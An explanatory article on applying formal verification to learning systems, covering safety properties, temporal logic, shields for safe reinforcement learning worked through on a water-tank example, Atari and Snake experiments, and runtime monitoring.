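# Safe learning and runtime monitoring: two ways of applying formal verification to learning systems

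## Why can a learning system not simply be proved correct before it is used?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. It suits systems whose designers know exactly what they have built, such as a circuit or a device driver. In a learning system, data and often the system's own experience shape much of the behaviour. A robot that improves its gait by trial and error changes how it walks as it learns, and its designers cannot list every possible gait in advance.

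Two lines of research still try to give such systems formal guarantees. Safe learning constrains how a system learns, or what it can learn, so that it meets its requirement. Runtime monitoring does not change the learning, but checks the system's behaviour against the requirement, either during operation or afterwards from a recording.

### What a proof in advance consists of

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes the standard procedure for formal verification. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ, and outputs yes or no depending on whether S satisfies Φ when it runs in E. If the output is no, the verifier normally also gives a counterexample, a run that shows how the violation happens.

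Traces make the word "satisfies" exact. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one run of a system. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, treat a property as a set of traces, and a specification as the written text that denotes the set. To prove the system correct is then to prove an inclusion:

```
traces that S can produce in E  ⊆  traces that Φ allows
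```

Testing samples the left-hand side. A proof covers all of it, including the runs that nobody thought to test.

Much of the work on learning systems concerns safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) formally define a safety property as one where every trace that violates the specification has a finite initial part that no continuation could repair. "The tank never runs dry" is a safety property. "The tank will some day be full" is a liveness property, the standard term, also used in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*. No finite trace can violate it, because the tank may still fill up later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. If the tank has to be full within the hour and is not, the trace of that hour shows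 the violation.

Requirements like these must be written in a language that can express order and time. Linear temporal logic, a common choice, adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "if … then". G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and X φ means that it holds in the next step. F φ means that φ holds sooner or later, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does.

### A water tank

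Alshiekh and colleagues use a small example that is simple enough to follow by hand. A hot-water tank holds at most 100 litres. A valve controls the inflow, which lies between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open and is zero when it is closed. The outflow varies between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the controller has no say in it. Switching wears out the valve, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. The tank must never run empty and never fill up. With one time step per second, the specification is:

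```
  G (level > 0)
∧ G (level < 100)
∧ G ((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))
∧ G ((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first two lines mean that the level is always above zero and below 100 litres. The third means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The fourth is the same rule with open and closed swapped. All four are safety properties. For example, a trace in which the valve goes open, closed, open violates the third line at its third entry, and nothing later in the trace can undo the violation.

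For a fixed controller, the proof is short. Suppose the controller reads the level every second, opens the valve at 20 litres or less, closes it at 80 or more, and otherwise leaves it alone. The tank starts somewhere between those two levels. With the valve open, the level changes by inflow minus outflow, which is between 0 and 2 litres a second, so it never falls. With the valve closed, the level changes by between −1 and 0 litres a second, so it never rises. The controller therefore opens the valve before the level drops below 19 litres and closes it before the level passes 82. Between switches, the level must change by at least 60 litres, which takes at least 30 seconds on the way up and 60 on the way down, so the three-second rule also holds.

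This short argument covers infinitely many traces, with every pattern of inflow and outflow within the stated ranges, but it depends on those ranges. If someone fits a larger tap and the outflow can reach 3 litres a second, the level can fall even with the valve open, and the tank can run dry although the argument contains no mistake.

### When the controller learns

Learning is useful for this tank because the heater's energy consumption depends on the filling level in a way the engineers do not know. Keeping the tank between 19 and 82 litres would not require learning. In the lecture slides *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, Ehlers (2019) argues that people turn to learning when a phenomenon is hard to describe or partly unknown, and that they often still know some boundary conditions it has to respect. This is Ehlers's response to the objection that verifying learned systems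 makes little sense because people with a good specification would not have needed learning. The rule against overflowing is one such boundary condition, and the engineers know it exactly.

Reinforcement learning is a standard method for such a task. An agent picks an action, observes what state follows, receives a number (the reward), and over many repetitions adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each transition, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. For the tank, a state could be the level together with the recent valve settings, the actions are "open" and "close", and the reward could be the energy consumed with a minus sign in front. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, often a neural network.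 The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of the return,

```
R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …
```

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The proof for the engineer's controller used the fixed numbers 20 and 80, but a learning agent has no such numbers because every update changes its policy. Seshia and colleagues see two ways to handle this through proof: account for all future changes at design time, or verify repeatedly as the system evolves. The first fails for an unconstrained learner in the tank, because the agent might learn to leave the valve open permanently. With full inflow and no outflow, a half-full tank would then reach its capacity in 25 seconds. The claim that every policy the agent could learn is safe is therefore false, and a better prover would not help. The claim can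 become true only if something rules out the bad policies or the bad actions, which is what safe learning tries to do.

Verifying the policy again after each update is not enough, because the agent also has to explore. An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never find out whether another was better, so learning algorithms deliberately try others. A common scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and the random action is equally likely to be opening or closing the valve, the agent does the opposite of its best-rated action with probability 0.05 at each step, even if its best-rated actions are proved to obey the valve rule. The valve has to stay put for two steps after a switch, so the chance of a violation after each switch is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent. García and Fernández (2015) remark in *A Comprehensive Survey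 on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods do not take risk into account, and that random exploration can lead to states that damage the agent or injure something else.

According to the 2025 article on shields, penalties in the reward, such as a large one for an overflow, can increase safety but do not guarantee it, either while the agent explores or later, when it acts on the best of what it knows. One reason is that the agent maximises an average. García and Fernández reproduce an example that Heger published in 1994, in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. In the worst case the first yields 44 + 2γ and the second still yields 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return picks the first, and accepts the chance of a very bad outcome for one extra unit on average. Another reason is that the agent learns from a penalty only after it has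 met that penalty or something like it. Alshiekh and colleagues make the more general point that an agent needs knowledge from outside the learning process to explore without ever visiting an undesirable state.

### What the verifier would have to know

Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the remaining obstacles concern the three inputs to the verifier and the verifier itself. The tank example was easy in all these respects. Seshia and colleagues work with a harder case, an automatic emergency brake in a car, where a neural network classifies camera images and a controller brakes when an obstacle comes too close.

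The first difficulty is modelling the environment. A device driver has a well-defined interface with the outside world, but a car in traffic shares the road with human drivers and pedestrians, and it may be impossible even to name all the variables that matter. The traditional way to handle missing detail is to use a model that allows every behaviour the real environment can show, and possibly more. The tank model, for example, lets the inflow jump about between 1 and 2 litres, however a real pipe behaves. A proof that holds for such a model also holds for the real environment. But the more behaviour a model allows, the more failures it includes that could never really happen. If any car on the road may swerve at any moment, no driving policy passes, and Seshia and colleagues expect so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. They suggest using probabilities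 where someone can estimate them reliably and the more permissive kind of model elsewhere. Probabilities derived from data are only estimates, so the model must represent that uncertainty too.

The property to be proved is no easier to specify. Stating that the network classifies pedestrians correctly would require a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which Seshia and colleagues consider extremely difficult, if not impossible. Machine learning instead uses a set of labelled examples, which fixes the right answer only for those images. Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole car first. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" can be stated formally because it concerns positions. From this requirement, they propose to derive the conditions that the network's outputs must satisfy for the car to keep its distance. These conditions form a partial specification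 that is sufficient for analysing the network, though it does not define a pedestrian.

Neural networks and their input spaces are also too large to search exhaustively. The camera in their example produces colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and the number of possible images has more than four million digits. The networks they used had up to 60 million parameters. A verifier therefore has to replace the network with a simpler abstraction and analyse that instead.

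Seshia and colleagues add that verifying such systems is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Their example is the linear hybrid system, which switches between discrete modes while continuous quantities change at linearly constrained rates. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it can reach a given state. This result may deserve limited weight, because it rules out a universal method but not a proof for a particular system. The tank, with its two valve settings and its rising and falling level, is itself a linear hybrid system, and its proof took a paragraph.

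Verification of trained networks succeeds on some problems. One example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions. The networks replace a 2-gigabyte table of advisories that was too large for the hardware. Ehlers cites a property that researchers have formalised for them, which requires one particular advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This property is easy to write down because the network receives distance and speed directly as inputs. A camera image does not provide such quantities directly. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, still lists serious problems of scale for formal verification, along with the need to make assumptions about the environment and the lack of an analytical form for most properties that concern meaning. Faster computers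 and better provers would help with scale, but they would not supply a missing model of traffic or a missing definition of a pedestrian.

### Constraining the learner and checking the run

Most of the remedies Seshia and colleagues propose aim to make more proofs possible at design time, through better environment models, system-level specifications, abstractions of networks and methods that verify a system piece by piece. They also recommend building the learned component from the specification where possible, for instance by using a search for counterexamples to guide training. Their two further proposals correspond to safe learning and runtime monitoring.

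One approach, "safe learning by design", analyses or constrains the learning component at design time so that it operates safely within stated assumptions. The main example comes from control engineering, where engineers compute a safety envelope in advance and a learning algorithm then tunes the controller inside it. In the tank, the envelope would have to exclude the policy that never closes the valve. To prove the system safe, engineers no longer need to predict what the agent will learn, as long as everything it can do inside the envelope is safe.

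The other proposal is run-time assurance, which means checking the system while it operates and responding to an actual or imminent violation, for example by handing control to a simpler, verified controller. Seshia and colleagues argue that verification is undecidable in most instances and environments are hard to model, so a design-time proof will usually need restrictive assumptions. Those assumptions can fail once the system is in use, as they did with the larger tap, so they have to be monitored while it runs. Ideally, the design process would produce the weakest assumptions that make the proof work, in a form that sensors can check. Seshia and colleagues had managed this only in very simple cases, and they describe the general problem as largely unsolved. Their argument is also stronger for a missing model than for a missing specification, because a monitor can work without a model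 of the pipes but still needs a definition of a violation.

Runtime monitoring began with ordinary software. Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that their late-1990s project grew out of frustration with the difficulty of static verification. Monitoring looked practical but had no formal framework. *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications* (Lee, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) placed the method between verification, which shows that a design is correct but not that its implementation is, and testing, which validates the implementation only in part. Havelund and Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, reported in *Monitoring Java Programs with Java PathExplorer* (2001) that their tools for exploring every state of a program could handle a few million states and failed on large programs. In a trial on 90,000 lines of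 rover control code, their monitoring software found a potential deadlock that testing had missed. The field's usual name, runtime verification, comes from a workshop founded in 2001, although Bartocci and colleagues note that members of the field still disagree about how "verification" differs from "monitoring".

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A proof must show that every trace the system can produce is one the property allows, whereas a runtime monitor reads one trace and reports whether the property is satisfied, violated or still undecided. This is much easier and requires no model of the system, so the monitor can treat the system as a black box. However, its verdict applies only to that run. A monitor on its own also prevents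 nothing. If it reports that a 100-litre tank has reached 100 litres, the tank is already full. Leucker and Schallhart expected runtime verification to become important for adaptive systems, whose behaviour changes over time and is hard to analyse before execution.

Safe learning has separate origins. García and Fernández trace work on safe reinforcement learning to the early 1990s, including a 1992 method by Clouse and Utgoff in which a teacher supplies actions to the learner, and Heger's 1994 proposal to maximise the worst-case return instead of the average. They define the field broadly, as learning reward-maximising policies for problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both. An algorithm can qualify just by crashing less often. Alshiekh and colleagues, who come from formal methods, define safe reinforcement learning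 much more strictly, as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification in temporal logic throughout both learning and execution. By that standard, an agent controlling the tank may waste any amount of energy while it learns to use the heater, but it must never let the tank overflow, even while learning.

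## How does a shield keep a learning agent safe while it explores?

Alshiekh and colleagues meet their strict definition by adding a program called a shield to the loop between the agent and its environment. Engineers compute the shield before learning begins, from the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. During learning, the shield allows only actions after which the agent can still stay safe. The agent can still explore at random, because the shield blocks dangerous actions before they reach the environment. The idea comes from Bloem and others, who had proposed shields for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs.

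A shield has to act before a violation is imminent. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres, the valve is closed and the agent wants to open it. Opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment, but it then has to stay open for three seconds, and the level can reach 99 litres after two. The agent must then either risk filling the tank or break the valve rule. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that enforcement methods for ordinary software usually check only the trace and step in when it is about to violate the specification. This may be too late for a learning agent, so a shield has to plan ahead, which requires information about what the environment can do.

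### From the specification to a game

The first step is to turn the specification into a safety automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as the trace violates the specification. Known algorithms produce such an automaton for any safety property in linear temporal logic. For the valve rule, the automaton must track the valve's current setting and how much longer that setting must last. It therefore distinguishes six situations, because the valve can be open or closed with two, one or no seconds left to wait.

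The environment abstraction is a second automaton that reads the same observations and actions. It is the same permissive kind of model as in the hand proof for the tank, and it can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For the tank, it only needs to track the level in whole litres. With the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by 1. The model omits the heater, so the engineers can build it without knowing the very thing the agent is supposed to learn. The abstraction can be finite even when the real environment has infinitely many states.

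The third step combines the two automata into a safety game. Each game state consists of one state from each automaton. The environment picks the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and the system picks the action. The system wins if the play never reaches a violation. The game doesn't use probabilities, since the environment may make the worst possible move every time. The tank's game has 602 states, about the product of six valve situations and a hundred levels. The total includes one error state for all violations and one state for all cases where the environment has left the abstraction.

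The fourth step finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The calculation works backwards from the violations:

```
D₀    =  all states that violate the specification
Dₙ₊₁  =  Dₙ, plus every state where, for each action of the agent,
         the environment has a reply that leads into Dₙ
```

It repeats the second line until it finds no new states. The states that remain outside form the winning region, W. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the game. In each state, the shield then allows exactly the actions that are certain to lead into W.

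### The tank's shield

An almost empty tank shows how the rounds work. D₀ contains the empty tank. The first round adds the state with 1 litre, the valve closed and one second left to wait, because the agent is not yet allowed to open the valve and the outflow can take the last litre. The second round adds the state with 2 litres, the valve closed and two seconds left to wait, because it can become the state added in the first round.

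If the tank holds 3 litres and the valve is open and free to move, the shield forbids the agent from closing it. One second after closing, the tank may hold only 2 litres with two more seconds to wait before the valve can move again, which is a losing state. The 3-litre state itself is still in the winning region, because the agent can leave the valve open and the level will not fall. At 4 litres, the shield allows closing, because at least 1 litre will remain three seconds later, when the valve may open again.

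At the upper end the steps are twice as large. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the level can go to 96, 98 and 100 before the valve may close. If it opens at 93, the level can go to 95, 97 and 99, and then the valve closes in time. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4. It must also force a switch in a few states. A closed valve has to open at 1 litre, and an open valve has to close at 98.

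The engineer's fixed controller kept the level roughly between 19 and 82 litres. Under the shield, the agent can use nearly the whole tank while it searches for a setting that saves energy. The shield is still cautious, because it does not account for how likely each event is. At 3 litres, for example, it forbids closing the valve, even though closing it would do no harm if nobody drew water for the next three seconds. Shields with probability thresholds are less strict because they accept a small risk.

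### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing the shield either before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and substitutes a safe one if necessary. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, a preemptive shield would offer only "stay closed". If the agent chose "open" under a post-posed shield, the shield would send "stay closed" to the valve instead.

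A preemptive shield leaves the final decision to the agent. It suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several common algorithms have versions that do. It can be hard to fit into other algorithms. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent sees the result of an action it did not propose. If the learning algorithm credits that result to the proposed action, the agent learns something false about it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action that the environment received, and some schemes also penalise the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then picks the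 highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

### Two proofs

The first proof shows that the shield is correct, meaning that it always has an action to offer and that every trace satisfies the specification. Suppose the game starts in the winning region W. By the construction of W, whatever the environment shows next, at least one action leads to another state in W. The shield can therefore always offer an action, and by induction the game never leaves W. Since W contains no violating state, the trace never violates the specification. The proof does not depend on the agent's policy, learning algorithm or stage of training, so it holds for an untrained agent as well as a fully trained one, as long as the shield stays on.

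The proof holds only if the system starts inside the winning region. If the tank could hold only 5 litres, opening the valve could overfill it within three seconds, and keeping the valve closed could run the tank dry. No shield exists for such a tank, so the engineers would have to relax a requirement or change the equipment.

The second proof shows minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Correctness doesn't guarantee this, since a shield that never let the agent do anything new could also be correct. If the shield blocks an action after some history, the environment player can force a violation after that action using only moves the abstraction allows. Because the specification is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps.

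Alshiekh and colleagues construct another environment, a Markov decision process in which all moves allowed by the abstraction are equally likely. This environment is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and every finite sequence of allowed moves has a positive probability in it, including those that end in the violation. If the agent took the blocked action, it would therefore face some probability of a violation no matter what it did afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment the abstraction covers must block the action.

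What counts as "minimal" therefore depends on the abstraction. If the outflow in the real building never exceeds half a litre a second, closing the valve at 3 litres is harmless, because at least 1.5 litres remain after three seconds. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows an outflow of 1 litre a second. A coarser abstraction is easier to build but makes the shield block more actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues warn in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) that an over-restrictive shield can keep the agent from exploring properly and finding its best policy.

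### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find an optimal policy in any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that this guarantee still holds when a shield interferes with the agent's actions, because the environment and the shield together form a new Markov decision process, which the proof also covers. Under a preemptive shield, the new process is the old one with the unsafe actions removed, so the agent finds the best policy that uses only the remaining actions.

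The argument holds only if the agent can observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment. In the tank, when the level is 50 litres, the valve may be free to move or may have two seconds left to wait. An agent that saw only the level would find that the same choice sometimes worked and sometimes did not, for no visible reason. For simple requirements such as "never enter these states", the agent does not need to observe the shield's state, provided that the current observation already determines the state of the abstraction.

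The shield must also stay the same over time. If a post-posed shield picks a replacement at random, for example, the probabilities may depend on the current state and the agent's ranking, but the rule that sets them must not change during training. The argument only preserves a convergence guarantee that the algorithm already has. Algorithms that store their estimates in a table often have one, but convergence is much less certain with neural networks, whether or not a shield is present.

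### When the real environment leaves the abstraction

The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the environment makes a move that the abstraction rules out, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the system has permanently won. This rule is there because the system has to succeed only in environments that fit the abstraction. Without it, the shield would block actions because of events that the engineers had declared impossible.

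The shield therefore guarantees that the trace will not violate the specification unless the environment first leaves the abstraction. Once it does, every action counts as winning in the resulting paradise state, so a shield built exactly this way stops blocking anything.

Suppose a plumber fits a wider inlet that delivers 3 litres a second, and nobody updates the model. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield allows. One second later the level is 96, and a rise of 3 litres contradicts the abstraction. The valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which can take the level to 99 and then past the brim. The mismatch appears before the overflow, but by then no action that respects the valve rule can prevent the overflow. Engineers can use such a mismatch as a warning that the model is wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also advises defining a fallback for states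 outside the winning region, such as braking or, for a drone, landing.

An error in the specification is harder to notice because no observation contradicts it. If the model labels a dangerous state as harmless, the shield lets the agent enter that state and gives no warning.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. In a grid of 9 by 9 cells, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a second grid, of 15 by 9 cells, it had to avoid a moving opponent. On a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the second grid, only the agent that submitted rankings of three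 actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

In the third task, a simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block, with a neural network choosing its heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. For the water tank, computing the shield took less than a second. Agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

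The remaining task was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent scored the same with the shield as without it, and never broke either rule when shielded.

These results confirm that the method works as proved, but the conditions were favourable. The models of the two grids were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need sensors to measure those inputs, and the guarantee would depend on those sensors.

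The faster learning is more surprising, and it recurs in later work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in a grid patrolled by an adversary. They computed the shield assuming that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary well, and the number of times it got caught kept rising throughout training. The shield probably speeds up learning by handling the hardest part of the task, so the agent can use its experience to learn the rest. Shielding need not speed up learning in every task. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that visiting unsafe states can also help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield takes this experience away.

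### Atari games as a test of scale

*Seaquest* needed only a small hand-made model because the two rules concerned depth, oxygen and divers. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tried to cover Atari games much more broadly, writing 43 safety properties for 31 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. An Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory, but that allows 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, and each game's rules are embedded in a program that is hard to interpret. Nobody had a usable abstraction, so they could not build a shield by solving a safety game.

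Giacobbe and colleagues first checked how safe existing agents were. They ran seven trained agents, based on five well-known learning algorithms, from 30 starting positions per property. Once the starting position was fixed, both the game and the agent were deterministic, so these runs covered every possible trace in the set-up. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 were safe in all runs. Of the 43 properties, only 4 held for every agent, and 24 held for none. One of those 24 was the overheating rule, even though an agent can always satisfy it by not firing for a moment.

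The shield in this study used the game emulator instead of a winning region. Before each move, it simulated the possible futures for a fixed number of steps and blocked every action that had no safe continuation within that bound. If no action had one, the shield did not change the agent's choice. With a bound of five steps and no retraining, two of the agents, DQN and IQN, satisfied all the properties that Giacobbe and colleagues class as shallow. A property is shallow if any violation can still be avoided at some point in the ten frames before it.

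A bounded search gives a weaker guarantee than a winning region. In the tank example, a shield that searched only two seconds ahead would let the agent open the valve at 94 litres, because the level cannot reach 100 until the third second. By the time the shield could detect the danger, the valve rule would forbid closing it. A bound of three seconds is enough for the tank, but nobody knows the right bound for an Atari game in advance. In *Bowling*, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. Even with the shield, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run of DQN, and 21 failed in every run of IQN.

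Raising the bound sharply increases the number of action sequences the shield may have to check. An Atari player has up to 18 actions, so five steps allow up to 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by 18. The shield usually avoids this search by trying the agent's own plan first and looking for alternatives only if that plan fails, but its worst-case running time is still exponential in the bound.

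Unlike the original proposal, Giacobbe and colleagues applied the shield to agents that had finished training, so their results do not concern exploration. They also had a perfect simulator, which a robot would lack. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the simulator with a model of the game that the agent learns. The shield looks ahead in this model, and a separately trained safe policy takes over when it predicts a violation. Such a shield can protect an agent during training, but its predictions depend on the accuracy of the learned model, and its guarantee is a bound on the probability of predicting a violation correctly.

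### The cost of synthesis, and shields computed on the way

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to its size, and the size multiplies with every object that matters for safety. One tank gives about 600 states, two tanks that share an inlet would give about 360,000, and four would give about 130 billion. Leaving out irrelevant features helps, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods handle environments with billions of states. However, Pranger and Könighofer know of only one available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own program Tempest. It lists the states one by one, which they say restricts it to small state spaces.

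Their 2026 paper deals mainly with connecting Tempest to Python, the programming language most people use to train agents. Tempest ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to connect to their own code. The new library, TempestPy, makes this connection automatically. Users still have to supply a model of the environment, except in a family of grid worlds for which the software generates one.

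In 2020, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues proposed a different way to save effort. An offline shield, computed in advance, covers every state, including the many that the agent will never visit. An online shield, computed while the agent runs, covers only what can happen soon. The method relies on the time between decisions, which many agents have. For example, a service robot that has entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. While it drives, the shield computes where the other robots could be by then and how risky each of the next corridors would be, so the results are ready when the robot arrives.

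Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake and must not collide with the other. The snakes turn only at crossings, so the shield can be computed while they move from one crossing to the next. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest of 200 measurements. At 20 steps the slowest took about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. For a similar game on a comparably large map, an earlier offline shield that looked only 10 steps ahead had taken about 6 hours to compute.

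In training, the shielded snake never lost a game by colliding. Afterwards, with the shield still in place, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

Online shielding has two drawbacks. First, the shield covers only a finite horizon, so the agent can still reach a state where every option is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, which makes this rarer but does not rule it out. Second, there is no upper limit on how long a computation may take. If the robot reaches the crossing before the shield has finished, it has to wait, and waiting must be safe. Stopping for a second is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a motorway. Online shielding therefore works well for high-level decisions with time between them and poorly for tasks that need a new decision at every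 moment.

### Requirements that never expire, or that change

The shields described so far enforce safety properties. Many tasks also involve liveness, such as "the robot keeps returning to the charging station". It is not obvious when a shield should intervene to enforce this requirement, because however long the robot has stayed away, it may still return without help. A safety shield is enough if the agent tries every permitted action from time to time. The shield then only has to stop the agent from making the goal unreachable, for instance by draining the battery. But an agent that follows a fixed policy may never take the right action, in which case something has to force it to.

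*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-posed shield that does this for all ω-regular properties, a large class that includes safety, liveness and combinations of them. As before, an algorithm solves a game. It produces a strategy template, which attaches simple local rules to the actions. The agent must never take certain actions, and it must eventually stop taking certain others. If it keeps returning to a place where actions from a third group are available, it must also keep taking actions from that group.

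The shield enforces these rules by changing the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions. If the policy gives action a the probability μ(a), the shield first replaces it with a weight:

```
forbidden action:             0
action to give up:            μ(a) − γ · (times taken so far)
action needed for progress:   μ(a) + γ · (visits since the group was last used)
```

The shield then sets negative weights to zero, rescales the rest to add to 1, removes every action whose weight is at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again. The number γ controls how strongly the shield adjusts the weights.

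A robot at a certain junction might go back to work with probability 0.98 and turn towards the charger with probability 0.02. Suppose γ and θ are both 0.1. After five visits without a turn towards the charger, the weight of that turn has grown to 0.52, so its probability is 0.52/1.5, or about 0.35. After 88 such visits, the probability of going back to work has fallen to 0.1, and the shield removes that option. The robot then has to turn towards the charger, and the count starts again. With a larger γ, the robot would have to turn sooner.

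Operators can change γ while the robot is running, for example when the battery is low. They can also add requirements, and the shield then merges the template for the new requirement with the existing one. If a motor fails, the shield treats the affected movement as forbidden. At the moment of the change, the system must be in a state from which it can satisfy all the requirements together. For example, if a tank already holds 97 litres when a new rule limits it to 95, no shield can prevent the violation.

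Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the specification and that, under certain conditions on the environment, a small enough γ keeps its reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. In their main experiment, they trained robots to collect rewards in 383 randomly generated grids, then required them to keep visiting a particular region. For the same loss of reward, their shield brought the robots to the region far more often than adding random moves did. They could not compare it with the most similar earlier shields, because those tools were not accessible. They also used the shield in *LunarLander* to direct a simulated spacecraft to the landing pad, since its original policy landed safely but not always on the pad. They provide video recordings of this test but no success rates.

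Their method expands the requirements a shield can enforce on policies that have already been trained. It requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For an agent that is still exploring, the safety game continues to provide the strongest guarantee, but it requires a finite abstraction that is small enough to solve and includes everything the real environment can do.

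## What if the environment is random, partly unknown or continuous?

The tank's shield was computed from a safety game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, the engineers know every move it can make, and the number of states is finite. In most real systems, at least one of these conditions fails. Engineers can still work out which actions are safe, but the guarantee is weaker or takes more computation.

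### Actions with a small risk

The tank's shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres, because three seconds of full outflow would empty the tank. Suppose the engineers measure the outflow and find that in each second it is 1 litre with probability 0.1 and otherwise zero, independently of the other seconds. Closing the valve at 3 litres empties the tank with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. At 2 litres the probability is 0.028, because outflow in any two of the three seconds is enough to empty it.

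The safety value of an action is the probability that the system stays safe if the agent takes the action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. Closing the valve has a safety value of 0.999 at 3 litres and 0.972 at 2 litres. Pranger and Könighofer use the complement of this number, the risk:

```
risk(s, a)  =  sum over next states s′ of
               P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)
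```

Their shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent may close the valve at 3 litres but not at 2. If the risk of every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Jansen and colleagues proposed a shield with a relative threshold, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a δ-shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. It compares the risk of an action with the lowest risk available in the same state. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice that lowest risk. If some action carries no risk, twice the lowest risk is still zero, so the shield blocks every risky action whatever the value of δ. Leaving the valve open at 3 litres carries no risk, so this shield would still forbid closing it. Heck and colleagues therefore also test a variant that permits a fixed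 amount of extra risk.

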